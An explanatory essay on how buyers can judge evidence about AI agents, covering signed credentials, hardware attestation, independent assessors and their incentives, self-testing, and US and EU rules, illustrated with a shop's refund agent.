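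Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, reject a single score for software written by agents, because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. They would mark each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and leave the decision to a person. Hsu and colleagues also keep their measures separate. A combined score can still help a buyer choose a shortlist from hundreds of agents, if she first removes those that fail her minimum requirements.

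### What a signature proves

Some services sign their results with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then use software to confirm that the secret key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. AgentTrust issues its signed results as "verifiable credentials", a format from the web standards body W3C.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe how one agent could check another's credentials before working with it. Suppose the shop's agent needs to deal with a courier's agent, which has an identifier on a blockchain that leads to its public key. The check has three steps:

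1. The shop's agent sends a random number.
2. The courier's agent signs the number together with its credentials. This shows that it holds the secret key and isn't repeating an old message.
3. The shop's agent checks both signatures, whether it trusts the issuer, whether the credentials belong to this agent and whether they have expired.

In one sample credential, the agent has a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a general benchmark for agents. The issuer's signature would prove that the issuer awarded that score, but not that the benchmark resembles the agent's work, that the grading was right, or even that the issuer ran the test. The security proof in *AgentDID* assumes that issuers do their job correctly. The score is also an average of four parts, the lowest of which is 0.68.

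The credential remains valid if the operator changes the agent but keeps the key. Xu and colleagues partly address this problem with live checks. In one, the agent has to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a digital fingerprint of the text with its tools within a time limit. In another, the two agents compare fingerprints of their conversation to check whether either has lost part of it. These checks can show that an agent is online and that its tools respond, but they would not detect that the refund agent had started reading last year's returns policy.

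Signed logs are similarly limited, because a valid signature shows which key signed a record, not which model was running. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that an operator could switch to a cheaper model and still produce valid signatures. Sokolov's remedy uses a security chip that measures the software as the computer starts, then signs those measurements together with a fingerprint of the agent's output. In a small experiment, the method detected a changed model measurement, a resent old report and a forged output. However, the experiment emulated the chip and used a stand-in value instead of a real model. A shop that rents its model would also need the hosting company to adopt the method, because the shop doesn't control the servers.

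The word "verified" may refer only to identity. In Hood's draft, a "Verified" agent has passed an identity check when registering, for example by proving that its owner controls a certain web domain. An agent that passes this check could still get half its refunds wrong. AgentTrust similarly classes ERC-8004, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain, as an identity system and presents its own tests as the missing check on quality.

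### Who pays the assessor, and who checks the assessor

An outside assessor can still have reasons to please the company that built or operates an agent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the idea.

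At present, the company under test usually chooses and pays the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Shopping around can get a mediocre agent a pass even if every assessor is honest. If the agent has a 31% chance of passing each test, a vendor that commissions three separate tests has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can publish only that result.

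Under their proposal, companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose the assessors and pay them for completed work, whatever the result. Assessors would earn nothing extra for finding more faults, and couldn't sell companies help fixing them. The US board that oversees company auditors is a partial precedent. Compulsory fees fund the board, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

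The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of assessor. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to write down, before testing begins, the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need, then record and justify any later change. The shop then couldn't have the disputes dropped without a recorded reason after seeing how badly the agent had handled them.

Assessors also need access to records, which different companies may hold. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system, and couldn't give the state auditor complete and timely information. An assessor of the refund agent might need both the vendor's version history and the shop's payment records. If either company withholds something essential, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the assessor report "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't pass by withholding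 records. They would protect trade secrets with confidentiality agreements and secure rooms or systems for viewing data, and send disputes over access to an arbitrator.

An oversight body would check the assessors by reviewing a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. Assessors would also take proficiency tests, sometimes hidden among their ordinary cases. Each organization's licence would cover only certain kinds of work, so expertise in classroom tutoring software wouldn't automatically qualify it to assess a refund agent.

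Most of these bodies don't exist yet, and neither do agreed standards for an evaluator's competence. For now, a buyer has to ask the vendor who chose the assessor, how many assessments it commissioned and whether she can read the full report.

### When self-testing is enough

Kalkar and colleagues don't think every AI system needs an outside assessor. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might justify an outside assessment. Cost is also a reasonable argument against one. Suppose the refund agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, and 0.5% of them should never have been paid, so the shop loses $3,000 a month. If an outside assessment costs $30,000 and halves the losses, it takes 20 months to pay for itself, and the agent will have changed many times by then.

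Confidentiality is another reason. At Levels 1 and 2 of the Profile, no data leaves the company. At Level 3, the company either sends the evidence to the assessor or has the assessor work on site. For the refund agent, that evidence includes records of customers' addresses and complaints.

MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors the financial system, argues the opposite about cost. Realistic test environments and reliable answer keys are expensive, and the letter argues that no single company can build them efficiently, so a neutral organization should spread the cost across the industry. MLCommons is offering to be that organization. Its argument is strongest for tasks that many companies share, such as checking a payment, and weaker for tasks specific to one company, such as applying a shop's returns policy.

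A company that tests its own agent can still make the tester fairly independent. Sion and April studied this with three software services and 46 planted faults. One agent wrote the software and its own tests. A second agent, which saw neither the first agent's conversation nor its tests, caught more of the faults than those tests did. Using a model from a different provider for the second agent didn't improve detection. A few of the second agent's tests were wrong, so somebody had to check the failures they reported.

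These results concern software, but the shop could apply the same idea by having someone who has never seen the agent's instructions write test cases from the returns policy. Sion and April add that the builder shouldn't control the verifier, and the verifier shouldn't gain from a pass. The shop's tester therefore shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on the resolution rate. The shop can reasonably rely on this kind of self-test for its own decisions, but the test is weaker evidence for an outside buyer, who can't tell whether the shop left out an unfavourable result.

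### What the law requires

Few rules require a company to prove that an ordinary customer-service agent works. Even US banks have no model-risk guidance specific to agents. The federal banking agencies revised their model-risk guidance in April 2026, in a document known as SR 26-2, but a footnote quoted by MLCommons describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both. Banks must still manage the risks of agents through their broader risk-management practices, and the agencies have signalled that they will ask for public comment on AI.

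Some US states have begun to set up systems for outside verification, as Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws shows:

- California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state can officially recognise verification organizations, but no company has to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organizations. A company that passes may be able to use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.
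- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only for large developers of frontier models and only for catastrophic risks.

None of these laws requires the shop to have its refund agent verified.

The EU's AI Act is stricter, but its main requirements for testing, documentation and monitoring apply to "high-risk" systems, as Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, describe. These include systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Three articles of the Act bear directly on the kinds of evidence a buyer might want:

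- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release.

The Act doesn't set a minimum success rate, and for most high-risk uses other than biometrics, providers may assess their own systems. The version passed in 2024 would have applied these duties to lending and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so a buyer should check which date applies. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk in any case.

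For the shop, ordinary consumer law probably matters more. The FTC's case against Workado showed that a company advertising an accuracy figure needs competent and reliable evidence for it. A certificate for last spring's version of the agent may not be enough.
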